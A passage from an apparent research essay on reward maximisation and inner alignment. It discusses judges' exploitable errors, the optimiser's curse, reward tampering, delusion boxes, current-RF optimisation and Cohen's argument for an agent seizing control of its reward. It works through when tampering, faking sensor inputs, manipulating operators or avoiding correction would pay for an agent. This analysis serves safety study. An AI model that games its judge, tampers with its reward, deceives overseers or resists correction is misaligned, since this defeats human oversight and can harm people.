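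The researchers chose the paragraph as an arbitrary trigger and rewarded the model for responding to it, so its response isn't strong evidence that it cares about its grader above all. Rewriting requests as mathematics had worked almost as well, and that doesn't show that the model cares about mathematics. The reasons the model wrote may be more of the same rationalisation. However, it also responded to a paraphrase with none of the original wording, and it responded less when the user denied being a grader, so it had learned at least some of the paragraph's meaning.

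The experiment was also a single training run on a small model, with a reward designed to produce this behaviour. The contrastive method could help show what the model learned. Researchers could train two copies of the model on documents that give graders opposite tastes in something harmless, such as quotation marks, and then set the copies ordinary coding problems with no paragraph from John. If they followed their graders' tastes more closely than copies of the original gpt-oss-20b did, the model would have learned something about graders in general. If they didn't, it had probably learned to respond to a certain kind of message.

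## Why maximising a judge's score favours the judge's mistakes

Suppose an agent passed every such test, and its developers had good reason to think it cared mainly about its judge's score. Suppose also that the judge is a fixed function of plans, so the agent can't bribe or rewire it. Turner argues that a capable enough agent would still not do what the developers built the judge to reward.

### Bad plans that score well

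Take his diamond grader again as the judge. The designers want diamonds, but they have made the agent want high estimates. The argument then runs:

1. The agent carries out the highest-scoring plan it can find.
2. Some plans that produce hardly any diamonds score higher than every plan that produces a lot of them.
3. A capable enough agent finds one of these bad plans.
4. So a capable enough agent produces hardly any diamonds.

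The opening premise only spells out what inner alignment with the judge means for a competent agent. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the bad plans exist, which Turner defends by going through possible judges. One is a group of people with enhanced minds who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan before writing down a number, but studying some plan would confuse or impair them so badly that they stopped early and wrote down an enormous one. Another is a program that predicts the state of the world in 100 years and counts the diamonds. The top-scoring plan might then exploit a mistake in the prediction, or produce diamonds that last just long enough to be counted. A judge that relies on a neural network's learned concept of a diamond would give the highest score to whatever activates the concept most strongly, which may not be a diamond.

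One commenter argued that the 5,000-year judges could spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving their own minds and their AI helpers, then refuse to look at the plan if they still weren't sure that looking was safe. Turner replied that this works only if the whole procedure amounts to a perfectly robust function from plans to scores.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner says he is 95% confident that designers' objectives will have exploitable inputs that have nothing to do with what they were trying to grade. This figure is his judgement and isn't based on an experiment. The number of possible plans helps explain his pessimism. An agent with ten options at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ plans to choose from, and if the judge greatly overrates even one of them, the agent could choose that plan.

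Some judges are safe. For example, a judge could give a score of 1 to a single plan, such as sitting on a particular chair and chewing gum in an exact way, and 0 to everything else. Turner accepts this and limits his claim to plans that the designers couldn't have specified themselves. Within that limit, he thinks simple goals are no easier than complicated ones. He knows of no safe judge for planting flowers or moving a strawberry, and takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the grading rather than the goal.

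Another commenter doubted that an open-ended task makes a judge of plans easier to fool if the judge only evaluates plans in the agent's head. Turner thinks it does, because more can happen in the real world than in a game. It would be hard to create a position in the video game Dota 2 that manipulates the person assessing it, and much easier to create a real situation that plays on that person's insecurities.

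We still need to estimate how likely a search is to end on a bad plan. Treating the judge's mistakes as random errors helps us do this.

### The optimiser's curse

Even an unbiased judge will usually overrate the plan it scores highest. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the judge's score for each is its true worth plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge is right on average about each plan, but the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest error, and the largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5. The expected overestimate rises to 2.5 with 100 plans, 3.2 with 1,000, and 4.9 with a million.

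Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, warned decision analysts about this effect. They proposed a Bayesian remedy called "disciplined skepticism", which adjusts each estimate to account for what one expected beforehand. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, mentions an article published a year after theirs that overlapped heavily with it and also used a Bayesian analysis.

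To see how the remedy works, suppose that the worth of plans varies around 0 with a variance of 1. Plan A scores 6, but scores for plans of its kind have an error variance of 9. Plan B scores 4, with an error variance of 1. The expected worth of a plan is its score times the share of the variance that comes from worth:

- Plan A: 6 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.6
- Plan B: 4 × 1/(1 + 1) = 2

The correction therefore changes the choice from A to B. If all scores were equally reliable, the correction would shrink them all in proportion and the same plan would win, though people would be less disappointed by the result.

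The correction is useful to people who want good plans, but an agent that is inner-aligned with the judge wants high scores and has no reason to discount them. The designers would have to build the discount into the judge, and it would then depend on their estimates of how reliable each score is. Turner's essay on the subject quotes the objection that a wide enough search will probably find the flaws in those estimates too.

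### When harder search still helps

When all plans are equally good, their scores differ only because of the judge's errors, so a search for the highest score selects only for error. If some plans are better than others, a high score is evidence of worth as well as of error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which replaces some faulty simulation results, confirms that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

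Write a plan's score as S = V + X, where V is its worth and X is the judge's error. If V and X are independent and both standard normal, a plan that scores s has an expected worth of s/2, since worth and error contribute equally to the spread of scores. The winner then gets better as the search gets wider:

| Plans searched | Winner's average overestimate if all plans are equally good | Winner's average worth if worth varies as much as error |
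|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

In the last column, the winner is on average only half as good as its score suggests, but it is still far better than a typical plan. So the optimiser's curse alone doesn't establish Turner's conclusion. That conclusion requires errors large enough to outweigh any difference in worth, and a bell curve produces very few errors that large.

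A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so very large values are more common than in a light-tailed distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares the effects of light-tailed and heavy-tailed error when a plan is chosen at random from those scoring above a threshold, and the threshold is then raised. If error is independent of worth and has a light enough tail, and worth has no upper limit, the expected worth of the chosen plan rises without limit. If error has a heavy tail and worth a sufficiently lighter one, the expected worth falls back to that of a plan chosen without looking at the scores. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

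A worked example shows how different the two cases are. Let worth be standard normal again, but suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. (The minimum of 1 is harmless, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.) The table gives the average worth of a plan drawn at random from those with the best scores:

| Plans drawn from | Average worth, normal error | Average worth, heavy-tailed error |
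|---|---|---|
| The top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| The top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| The top 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The two judges are about equally useful under mild selection, but the second is almost useless under strong selection. An error of 10 or more occurs in one plan in a thousand, while a worth of 10 or more occurs in about one in 10²³, so nearly every plan with a very high score is an ordinary plan that the judge has greatly overrated.

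Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on the plan's worth. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that is unbiased at every level of worth and exactly right about very good and very bad plans, but erratic about mediocre ones, those with a worth between −1 and 1. If the errors on mediocre plans have a standard deviation of 2, a score above 6 comes from a mediocre plan over a million times as often as from a plan that deserves it. As the threshold rises, the expected worth of the chosen plan stops growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It should be 1, since the best of the mediocre plans need the smallest error to reach the threshold, but the point survives.)

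To find out which kind of judge developers have, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, both small by today's standards. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The team also searched for strings that one of the models would wrongly score highly. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. Yet researchers at OpenAI had found in 2023 that optimising hard against a reward model eventually makes the answers worse, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors do depend on quality.

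So whether harder search helps is an empirical question about a particular judge. It is difficult to answer for the cases that matter most, because Turner's argument concerns plans that only a very capable agent would find, and we can learn little about those plans from a sample of ordinary answers.

### Improving the judge along with the agent

One reply to Turner is that a judge needs to withstand only the agent it is judging. Designers could start with a weak agent and a judge good enough for it, then improve both together. Evaluating a plan also seems easier than coming up with one.

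This reply has some mathematical support when errors are normally distributed. If all plans are equally good and an agent searches a million instead of a thousand, the judge's errors have to shrink by only a third to keep the winning plan's overestimate at 3.2. With the heavy-tailed errors in the example above, the largest error is roughly 10 among a thousand plans and roughly 100 among a million, so the errors have to shrink tenfold to keep the overestimate from growing.

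Turner denies that evaluation is easier when whoever wrote the plan knows how the judge works and wrote it to get a high score. He is about 90% confident that designers won't train a secure judge, even if the judge is reasonably smarter than the agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he also objects that the judge would have to properly grade every plan the agent is smart enough to consider, at every stage, and asks why anyone would choose a scheme with such a demanding requirement. Shah thinks this overstates the requirement, because a judge can make mistakes as long as the agent can't exploit them.

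Designers could also train a varied group of judges and prefer plans on which they agree, as one commenter suggested. If 100 judges make independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of only 0.1. But averaging doesn't reduce errors the judges share, and judges trained on similar data probably share many. The commenter suspected that a superintelligence would still find a way to fool them.

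Adding an alarm that gives the lowest possible score to any suspicious plan doesn't help much either. The alarm becomes part of the judge, and the agent then looks for bad plans that don't set it off.

### Settling for less than the best

The agent could instead accept any plan that P scores above a threshold, which researchers call satisficing. It would no longer be maximising P's output, but we can still describe it as inner-aligned with a different procedure. That procedure outputs 1 for plans above the threshold and 0 for the rest, so all the plans that pass are tied.

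Turner worries that most plans scoring above a high threshold would be disastrous, so an agent that picks among them at random would probably choose a disastrous one. His argument rests on counting plans. Suppose the judge imagines how each plan would unfold, and something in the plan can persuade the imagined judge to give a huge score. The agent might deliver the persuasive argument itself, which fixes 60 of its 100 actions, or build a superintelligence to deliver it, which fixes only 50. With ten options for each remaining action, 10⁴⁰ plans take the direct route and 10⁵⁰ build the superintelligence, so an agent picking at random among these plans would almost certainly build it. The counts are invented, and nobody knows which route takes fewer actions, but the example shows why choosing at random isn't automatically safe.

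A cap on the score has a similar effect to a threshold. Turner grants that if scores can't exceed 1, some good plans may well get full marks, but he expects that a lot of bad ones will too. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case but can distort a task where extreme results matter. A stock-trading agent, for example, would have no reason to care how far a gain or loss goes beyond the cap.

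Quantilising uses a fixed fraction of plans instead of a threshold. The agent starts from a base distribution of plans, perhaps the plans a person might make, and draws at random from the top 10% by score. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the base distribution produces a catastrophic plan once in a million draws, the quantiliser picks one at most once in 100,000, however badly the judge overrates it. In the heavy-tailed example, drawing from the top 10% also gives much better plans than drawing from the top millionth. If errors are normally distributed, though, the average worth is only 1.2 when it could have been 3.5.

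Turner asks where the base distribution and the fraction would come from. If the base distribution makes all sequences of actions equally likely, he doubts that any fraction consists mostly of plans that make a lot of diamonds. Human plans are a more promising base because most of them are harmless, but an agent that stays close to them loses some of a powerful AI's usefulness.

Developers of language models often apply a related restraint by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original one. This limits how far the model's behaviour shifts on average, but not how much more likely a particular answer can become. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can receive an arbitrarily high average reward while the divergence stays close to zero and its answers get no better.

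A model can raise its average score with little divergence by occasionally producing plans that the judge greatly overrates. With the heavy-tailed errors above, about one plan in a million scores over 100. A model that produces such plans 1% of the time raises its average score by about 1.5, at a divergence of 0.08. About one plan in a billion scores over 1,000. Producing those plans only 0.1% of the time gives the same gain, and the divergence falls to 0.013. A quantiliser couldn't do this, because it limits how much more likely any plan can become, and the first model makes its high-scoring plans 10,000 times as likely as before and the second makes them a million times as likely. Kwa and colleagues add that training wouldn't necessarily find these policies, since many others also earn a high reward.

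### Considering fewer plans

People don't search through every possible plan. Turner says he usually considers at most three. If he is grumpy while thinking about one of several research directions, he may choose the wrong direction, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

Shah replied that whether a short list is safe depends on how the plans were chosen. Suppose a judge's errors are standard normal and it picks the highest-scoring of three equally good plans. If the three were chosen at random, the judge's expected overestimate of the plan it picks is 0.85. If an agent chose them from a million such plans for their high scores, the expected overestimate is 4.9. The agent could restrict itself to plans much like ones people have tried before, which Shah thinks would improve safety for a while. But people will eventually want new kinds of plans.

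Designers could also limit what the agent can do. Turner expects the problem to be fairly mild for an agent that chooses among a small number of simple actions and looks only one action ahead. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he thinks some actions will fool the judge and a smart agent will find them.

Another commenter worried that an agent that limits its search will lose to a competitor that doesn't. Turner thinks the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan has to work to protect its own judgement from the most misleading ones. That applies to agents that want good plans, but an agent that wants high scores doesn't need this protection, because a plan that fools the judge is the kind it is looking for.

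### Errors the agent cannot predict

According to a footnote in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Christiano later clarified that his two-step strategy doesn't require an objective that captures exactly what people want. The reward only has to track what people want in the situations the agent can reach, closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two will differ.

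In the notation above, an agent that wants a high score ranks plans by expected score, E[V] + E[X]. If the expected error E[X] is the same for every plan, given everything the agent knows, this gives the same ranking as expected worth, E[V]. Suppose a judge tosses a coin after reading each plan and adds or subtracts 3 marks. These errors are large, but the agent can't use them because it must choose a plan before the toss. In Turner's parable, the mother's weakness for the gym teacher causes much smaller errors, but her son can predict them.

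Christiano's condition is harder to meet than it looks, because an agent that can run the judge on a plan before choosing it can use the score to help predict the error. In the example where worth and error are both normally distributed, a plan that scores 6 has an expected error of 3, so the agent can predict a difference between score and worth, and the condition fails. Harder search still produced better plans in that example, so a judge can be useful without meeting the condition, although meeting it is enough to make a score safe to pursue in this sense.

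The condition depends on the agent as well as the judge. An error that a weak agent can't foresee may be obvious to a stronger one, as it was to the boy once he understood his mother better. Designers would have to keep finding and removing predictable errors as the agent improved, which brings back the difficulty of improving the judge and the agent together. But their task would be more modest, because they could leave alone any error that the agent couldn't foresee.

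### Whose errors a careful agent avoids

More broadly, Turner objects that the arrangement sets two parts of one system against each other. The agent uses its intelligence to look for ways to get a high score, while the judge needs ever more computation to avoid being fooled. He appeals to alignment researchers' non-adversarial principle, which says that designers shouldn't build a computation that is trying to harm them, even if they expect to stop it.

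Several commenters questioned whether the agent would behave this way, because an intelligent agent could notice that a very wide search tends to turn up plans that look better than they are, and decide not to search like that. Turner agrees that an agent that wants diamonds would avoid such a search, because a plan that only *seems* to produce diamonds would leave it with fewer diamonds. An agent that wants high scores can be careful too, like Shah's man with the electrodes, but about different mistakes.

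One commenter clarified the difference by dividing the judge into a part that predicts a plan's outcome and a part that scores that outcome. Suppose the predictor wrongly expects a cheap chemical process to yield a million diamonds. An agent that wants a high score for the actual outcome has a reason to correct the predictor, since the process won't produce the diamonds, while an agent that wants a high score for the plan has a reason to leave the mistake alone and propose the process. Only the second agent is inner-aligned with the judge of plans. The first is inner-aligned with the part that scores outcomes, and it may still exploit that part's mistakes.

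Reflection may not fully protect even an agent that wants to avoid errors. A commenter pointed out that people join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies even though they consider few ideas and would rather not be fooled. Turner replied that in these cases someone else was usually trying to mislead them. The commenter thought that many such beliefs came from sincere attempts to answer hard questions, and Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed.

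Shah also suggested that the judge might favour plans that make it harder to fool. The agent would then help remove the judge's weaknesses, because that would earn a high score. But another commenter noted that the judge would have to score at least one of these plans higher than every plan that fools it. Otherwise the agent would exploit the weaknesses instead of removing them.

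## The argument that no physical procedure is safe to maximise

A judge that is a fixed function of plans can make mistakes, but no agent can rewire it. Most real scores, however, come from physical machines. Suppose P's output is the number in the maze robot's memory cell. A robot that cares about this number can raise it by fetching the coin or by tampering with the cell, the button or the wire between them. Tampering could raise the number even if the judge never made a mistake.

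### From a physical machine to tampering

Turner gives the argument in a few sentences at the end of an appendix to *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. With its assumptions written out, it runs:

1. P runs on machinery in the physical world.
2. However high P's output is when the agent does what people want, altering the machinery would raise it further.
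3. The agent is able to alter the machinery.
4. The agent carries out the plan that it expects to produce the highest output.
5. So the agent alters the machinery.

Turner allows that the agent might do something else if that would raise the number further, but he doesn't expect it to be anything people wanted.

The argument applies even if P judges perfectly. Suppose nobody can fool the watcher in the maze, who presses the button only for honest runs. Each honest run puts a 1 in the cell, but a robot with access to the cell can still write in a 10. For this reason, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming". He says in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* that the term makes the problem sound avoidable, as if designers only had to specify the reward more carefully.

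Premise 1 is easy to overlook because textbook models of reinforcement learning keep the agent separate from its environment. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends such a model so that an agent's actions can change the agent's own components. The paper describes an AI that short-circuits its reward signal as "a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law".

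For a competent agent, premise 4 amounts to inner alignment with P. The argument therefore supports a prediction about what a competent, inner-aligned agent would do, but not about whether training would ever produce one.

### Penalties for tampering

Designers could make P subtract points for tampering, but Turner replies in a footnote that the penalties would apply only to a few early steps and that later gains would outweigh them.

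Suppose honest work produces an output of 1 at every step. Tampering takes ten steps, during which P outputs −50, and from then on the altered machine outputs 10 at every step for ever. The agent adds up future outputs with a discount factor γ. If we multiply each total by 1 − γ, we get a weighted average per step. For honest work this average is 1, so tampering wins if

γ¹⁰ · 10 − 50(1 − γ¹⁰) > 1

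| γ | Share of the weight on the ten penalised steps | Average output from tampering | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65% | −29.1 | Works honestly |
| 0.98 | 18% | −1.0 | Works honestly |
| 0.99 | 10% | 4.3 | Tampers |
| 0.999 | 1% | 9.4 | Tampers |

The agent switches to tampering when γ passes about 0.984. A harsher penalty would raise this threshold. At γ = 0.999, a penalty of about 900 per step would deter the agent, but if the altered machine could output 1,000 instead of 10, the penalty would have to be about 99,000.

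The duration of the penalty matters more than its size. Suppose the machine can only output numbers between −M and M, where M is very large, so the worst penalty is as extreme as the best result of tampering. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 then tampers unless the penalties last nearly 700 steps, which is how long they take to carry half of the total discounted weight.

Penalties from P itself end early because the agent replaces whatever was imposing them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that this happens even if the reward function takes account of everything the agent has done. Such a function could withhold reward from an agent with a history of tampering, but it has no effect once the agent has installed a different one.

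People can impose a lasting penalty, such as switching the agent off for good. If the agent then gets 0 for ever, and we ignore the short delay, the expected value of tampering is 10 times its chance of success. The agent would try it if that chance were above 10%.

### When honest work already earns the maximum

Premise 2 is false if P's output can't go any higher. Everitt and colleagues mention the extreme case of a reward function that gives the maximum in every situation, so an agent gains nothing by tampering. Such a function can't distinguish good work from bad. A more practical P would have a maximum output of 1 and give it only for honest work.

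A cap like this makes the agent much easier to deter. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.99 and successful tampering earns 1 for ever. If failed tampering means permanent shutdown, tampering is now worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%, compared with 10% before.

The agent may still have reason to protect the machine. Cohen and his co-authors write in The Conversation that an agent whose goal is for its camera to see a 1 forever can always use more energy to reduce the risk of damage to the camera from threats such as asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans". Cohen said in the interview that such an agent would act to raise its chance of success from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, because its goal sets no point at which an improvement is too small to pursue.

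So capping P shifts the agent's incentive from raising the number to securing it. If there is a 1% chance that people will eventually switch off an honest agent, and a 2% chance that an attempt to seize control would fail, the agent does better to stay honest. Once it is capable enough to reduce the chance of failure to 0.5%, it does better to seize control.

### Short horizons

The agent with γ = 0.9 in the table didn't tamper because the penalties came first. Without penalties, it would be much more willing to tamper. Suppose the agent only loses its ordinary output of 1 per step while tampering, and then gets 10 per step. At γ = 0.9 it would tamper if doing so took 21 steps or fewer, since 0.9²¹ × 10 is about 1.09, which is still more than 1. If writing to the memory cell took a single step, even an agent that cared only about the next output would do it.

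A short horizon is therefore a better defence against slow plans, such as taking control of the building, than against quick ones. Cohen finds it hard to imagine a disaster from an agent that cares only about its reward over the next hour, but he adds that if the agent could break the clock after an hour and a half, the signal that ends the hour might never arrive. Designers would have to ask how long it takes to break the clock rather than to seize power.

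He also describes a way to enforce the limit physically. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, where the agent can only display text and the operator rewards answers that seem good. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, or earlier if sensors detect a possible leak. The agent cares only about reward it receives before the episode ends, but it can learn from all its past episodes.

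In this room the agent might still manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers. Cohen considers that bad but not disastrous, because the agent has no reason to influence what the operator does after leaving the room. The arrangement limits the damage if the engineers can seal the room, but it doesn't stop the agent from pursuing P at the expense of what people want.

### Limited means

Premise 3 is false for many present systems. A chess program can only choose legal moves, and it's hard to see how any sequence of them could alter the computer that records who won.

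But even a game can give an agent more access than its designers realise. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of a *Super Mario* game that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Designers could isolate or encrypt the machinery that computes reward, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

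The restriction also limits how useful the agent can be. An agent that can run experiments, write software or manage a factory is useful because it can affect many things, and the machine that scores it may be one of them.

### Judging the future by the present function

The reply that designers have worked out in most detail changes how the agent evaluates its plans. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, proposed it in 2007 for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, and Everitt and colleagues call it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At each step, the agent:

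1. reads the reward function that is installed now;
2. simulates where each possible plan would lead;
3. scores every simulated future with the function it has just read, even if the plan would have replaced that function by then;
4. takes the first action of the best plan, and starts again.

Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, Θₜ the reward function installed at that time, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward it gives. When deciding at time k, an ordinary reward maximiser tries to maximise Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t. The new design maximises Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over the same times. Replacing Θₜ with Θₖ removes the incentive to install a function that gives higher rewards, because the agent compares its present options using only the function already installed at time k.

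We can see the effect in a version of the game from *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* in which the installed function starts out wrong. The agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there, but the function currently gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits a square that represents the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a marked square. With one diamond and two rocks on the board, three of its plans score as follows:

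| Plan | Score by the function installed at the end | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the settings alone and gather both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Flip the diamond setting and gather everything | 3 | 1 |

The ordinary reward maximiser tampers by flipping the settings, and it gathers everything. An agent that uses the present reward function gathers the rocks and leaves the settings alone.

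But the agent also avoids the user, which is another form of tampering. It foresees that after a correction it would start gathering diamonds, which it currently values at −1 each. Everitt and colleagues describe another version, which plans as though it will always follow its present reward function. This agent sees no harm in visiting the user, so it neither seeks the user out nor takes a detour to avoid them. In the game, the user corrects the function and the agent gathers the diamond. Designers have to choose between an agent that protects its function from accidents and one that lets people change it.

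One condition of these guarantees is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

This design avoids Turner's conclusion by rejecting premise 4. The agent cares about the value that a particular mathematical function assigns to future states of the world, rather than trying to maximise the number that the machine will output. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the design "a change to the utility function". The designers have given up inner alignment with the physical P and made the agent inner-aligned with a mathematical one. Errors in the mathematical P then matter in the same way as the errors of a judge that nobody can alter. The agent that gathers rocks is doing the wrong job even though it has never touched its settings.

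An agent could also treat the installed function as evidence about what people want. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that agents built to maximise reward would often have goals that conflict with people's. He proposed "value learners", which maximise a utility function that they have to learn about from evidence. Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar design, in which the agent gains nothing by falsifying the evidence, just as a doctor gains nothing by falsifying a blood test before choosing a treatment.

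An AI that treats people's instructions as evidence of their wishes has a reason to seek more evidence. This is usually good, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the AI might forcefully interrogate the user. The AI also needs correct assumptions about how people's instructions relate to their wishes. If it wrongly concludes that a correction contains no information, it will ignore the correction.

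### Delusion boxes and faked inputs

An agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function has no wish to change that function, but it may still want to feed it false observations. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a more extreme case in 2011, in which a highly capable AI builds a "delusion box" around itself and its reward function to control everything the function observes.

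In another version of the game, the agent and its reward function share a camera that shows only four squares of the board. The agent can cover parts of the lens with pictures of diamonds. The best strategy for an ordinary reward maximiser is to put a fake diamond over each of the four squares and then walk to the goal area. The reward function, working exactly as its designers wrote it, then gives the maximum reward.

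An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has a slight reason not to cover the lens, because then it couldn't see where it was going. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can fake that camera's view and keep its own clear.

One remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard in 2012, is to calculate reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what the camera shows. An agent that tapes up a picture of a diamond still believes the diamond is across the room, so it gets no reward for the picture.

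The remedy can remove the incentive to fake observations, but the reward function then has to recognise success from the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and a function that still used the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour. The agent might also find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

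### An agent that is unsure what its reward depends on

Turner's argument begins with an agent that already cares about the machine's output. Cohen and colleagues begin with the agent that wants reward but isn't sure what it depends on, and that holds a piece of paper between the magic box and its camera to find out. On Hear This Idea, Cohen set out six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
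2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of information.
3. It isn't overwhelmingly biased towards the hypothesis that reward depends on the box.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would let it take control of its reward and keep people from interfering.
6. It can beat less capable opponents at any game that it's possible to win.

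Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent runs the test and then pursues whatever the camera records. If assumptions 5 and 6 also hold, it can defeat people who try to stop it or who want to use the same energy for something else, such as growing food.

The value of a test depends on what the agent could gain from the answer. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that reward depends on the camera, and that if it does, controlling the camera would add 0.01 to its reward at each of the next million steps. The answer could be worth up to 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units of reward, so the agent should run a test that reduces its reward by 1 unit. If the chance were one in a billion and only five steps remained, the answer would be worth almost nothing.

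Cohen thinks assumption 3 fails for a chess program. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one that also involves a planet, a computer and people who might change its memory. An agent that works in the wider world needs to know about computers and cameras anyway, so the hypothesis about the camera adds little complexity.

An interviewer suggested showing the agent some false readings in training and telling it they don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a signal for "this doesn't count", such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the version without the button, but it still fits all the evidence. Cohen thought that many such complications might eventually make the agent dismiss the hypothesis, and he wanted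 researchers to investigate that possibility.

Assumption 2 fails for at least one agent that Cohen designed, a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. Some such hypothesis will usually predict a low reward for an unprecedented plan, so the agent tends to stick to familiar behaviour. Short horizons weaken assumption 4, because a test takes up a larger share of the time that the agent cares about.

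Other AIs may not protect against what assumption 6 describes. If they also want reward, Cohen expects a more advanced agent to offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and he sees no reason why they would refuse.

These assumptions make the argument easier to assess than a general warning about powerful AI, and they show how much it requires. For example, an agent could learn that its reward depends on the camera but still be unable to seize control. Assumption 5 would then fail, and an attempt to seize control would probably get the agent shut down.

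### Whether a trained agent would want this

Turner accepts that an agent inner-aligned with a physical P would tamper, but he doesn't expect deep reinforcement learning to produce such an agent, as he argues in *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Turner draws some of his evidence from people. His essay quotes a summary of a 1986 medical report on a woman who had an electrode in her brain for chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation intensely pleasurable and spent whole days on it, losing interest in her family and developing an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. Turner takes this as an example of what happens when someone optimises the brain's reward circuitry fairly competently. He argues that most people care about other things. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to maximise reward, even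 though past rewards helped to form his values.

The case shows that direct control of reward can take over a mind that used to care about other things, but not that such a mind will seek that control. Doctors implanted the electrode to treat her pain, and she discovered its other effects by using it.

In the interview, Cohen gave two replies to Turner's view. He doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it. He also thinks that some agents must treat an observation as evidence about their goal. An agent that moves from one unfamiliar video game to another has to find out what counts as success in each, perhaps from the score on the screen. It could interfere with whatever observation it relies on. A chatbot that learns during a conversation what its user wants could similarly come to pursue the words "perfect, that's great".

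Cohen said that evolution hasn't made people care mainly about having descendants because it is slow and can select only among lives that people actually live. For instance, it hasn't had time to adapt human desires to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world could test an agent in imagined new situations like this and correct the agent before those situations arise.

His reply about unfamiliar tasks is the stronger of the two, because it identifies a feature that the maze robot lacks and many useful agents will need. But an agent can use a score as evidence about its task without valuing the score for its own sake. A student who reads an examiner's comments to find out what went wrong in a proof may still care about the proof.

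A commenter on *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that Turner's essay was only about model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which don't give an agent an explicit model of the world to plan with. People do plan with such models, at least for important decisions, and the commenter doesn't think Turner's claim applies to people or to any other capable agent. The commenter expects capable AIs to pursue reward even more than people do, unless designers take great care to prevent it. This objection is a good reason not to extend Turner's prediction to every future system. But planning only makes an agent better at getting what it already wants, and a robot with a detailed model of the maze, the button and the memory cell could use that model to find coins.

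## Whether inner alignment with P is worth aiming for

Whether to aim for inner alignment with P depends on how it compares with other ways of giving an AI a goal. An agent that maximises a judge's score has a reason to look for the judge's mistakes, and one that maximises a number in a machine has a reason to tamper with the machine. Designers might accept these dangers if every alternative were worse.

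### Dividing the work

Separating inner from outer alignment promises to split one large problem into two smaller ones. Some researchers can look for a procedure whose output is safe to maximise while others work out how to make a model care about the output of a chosen procedure. The distinction can also serve as a checklist, as in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, where Hubinger (2020) judged each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness.

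Designers also control P much more directly than they control a network's values. They can read a reward function line by line, test it on invented cases and change it in an afternoon. In a dialogue in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner has an imagined defender of the distinction between inner and outer alignment make this point and add that there is a large body of theory about reward functions, including a theorem Turner proved.

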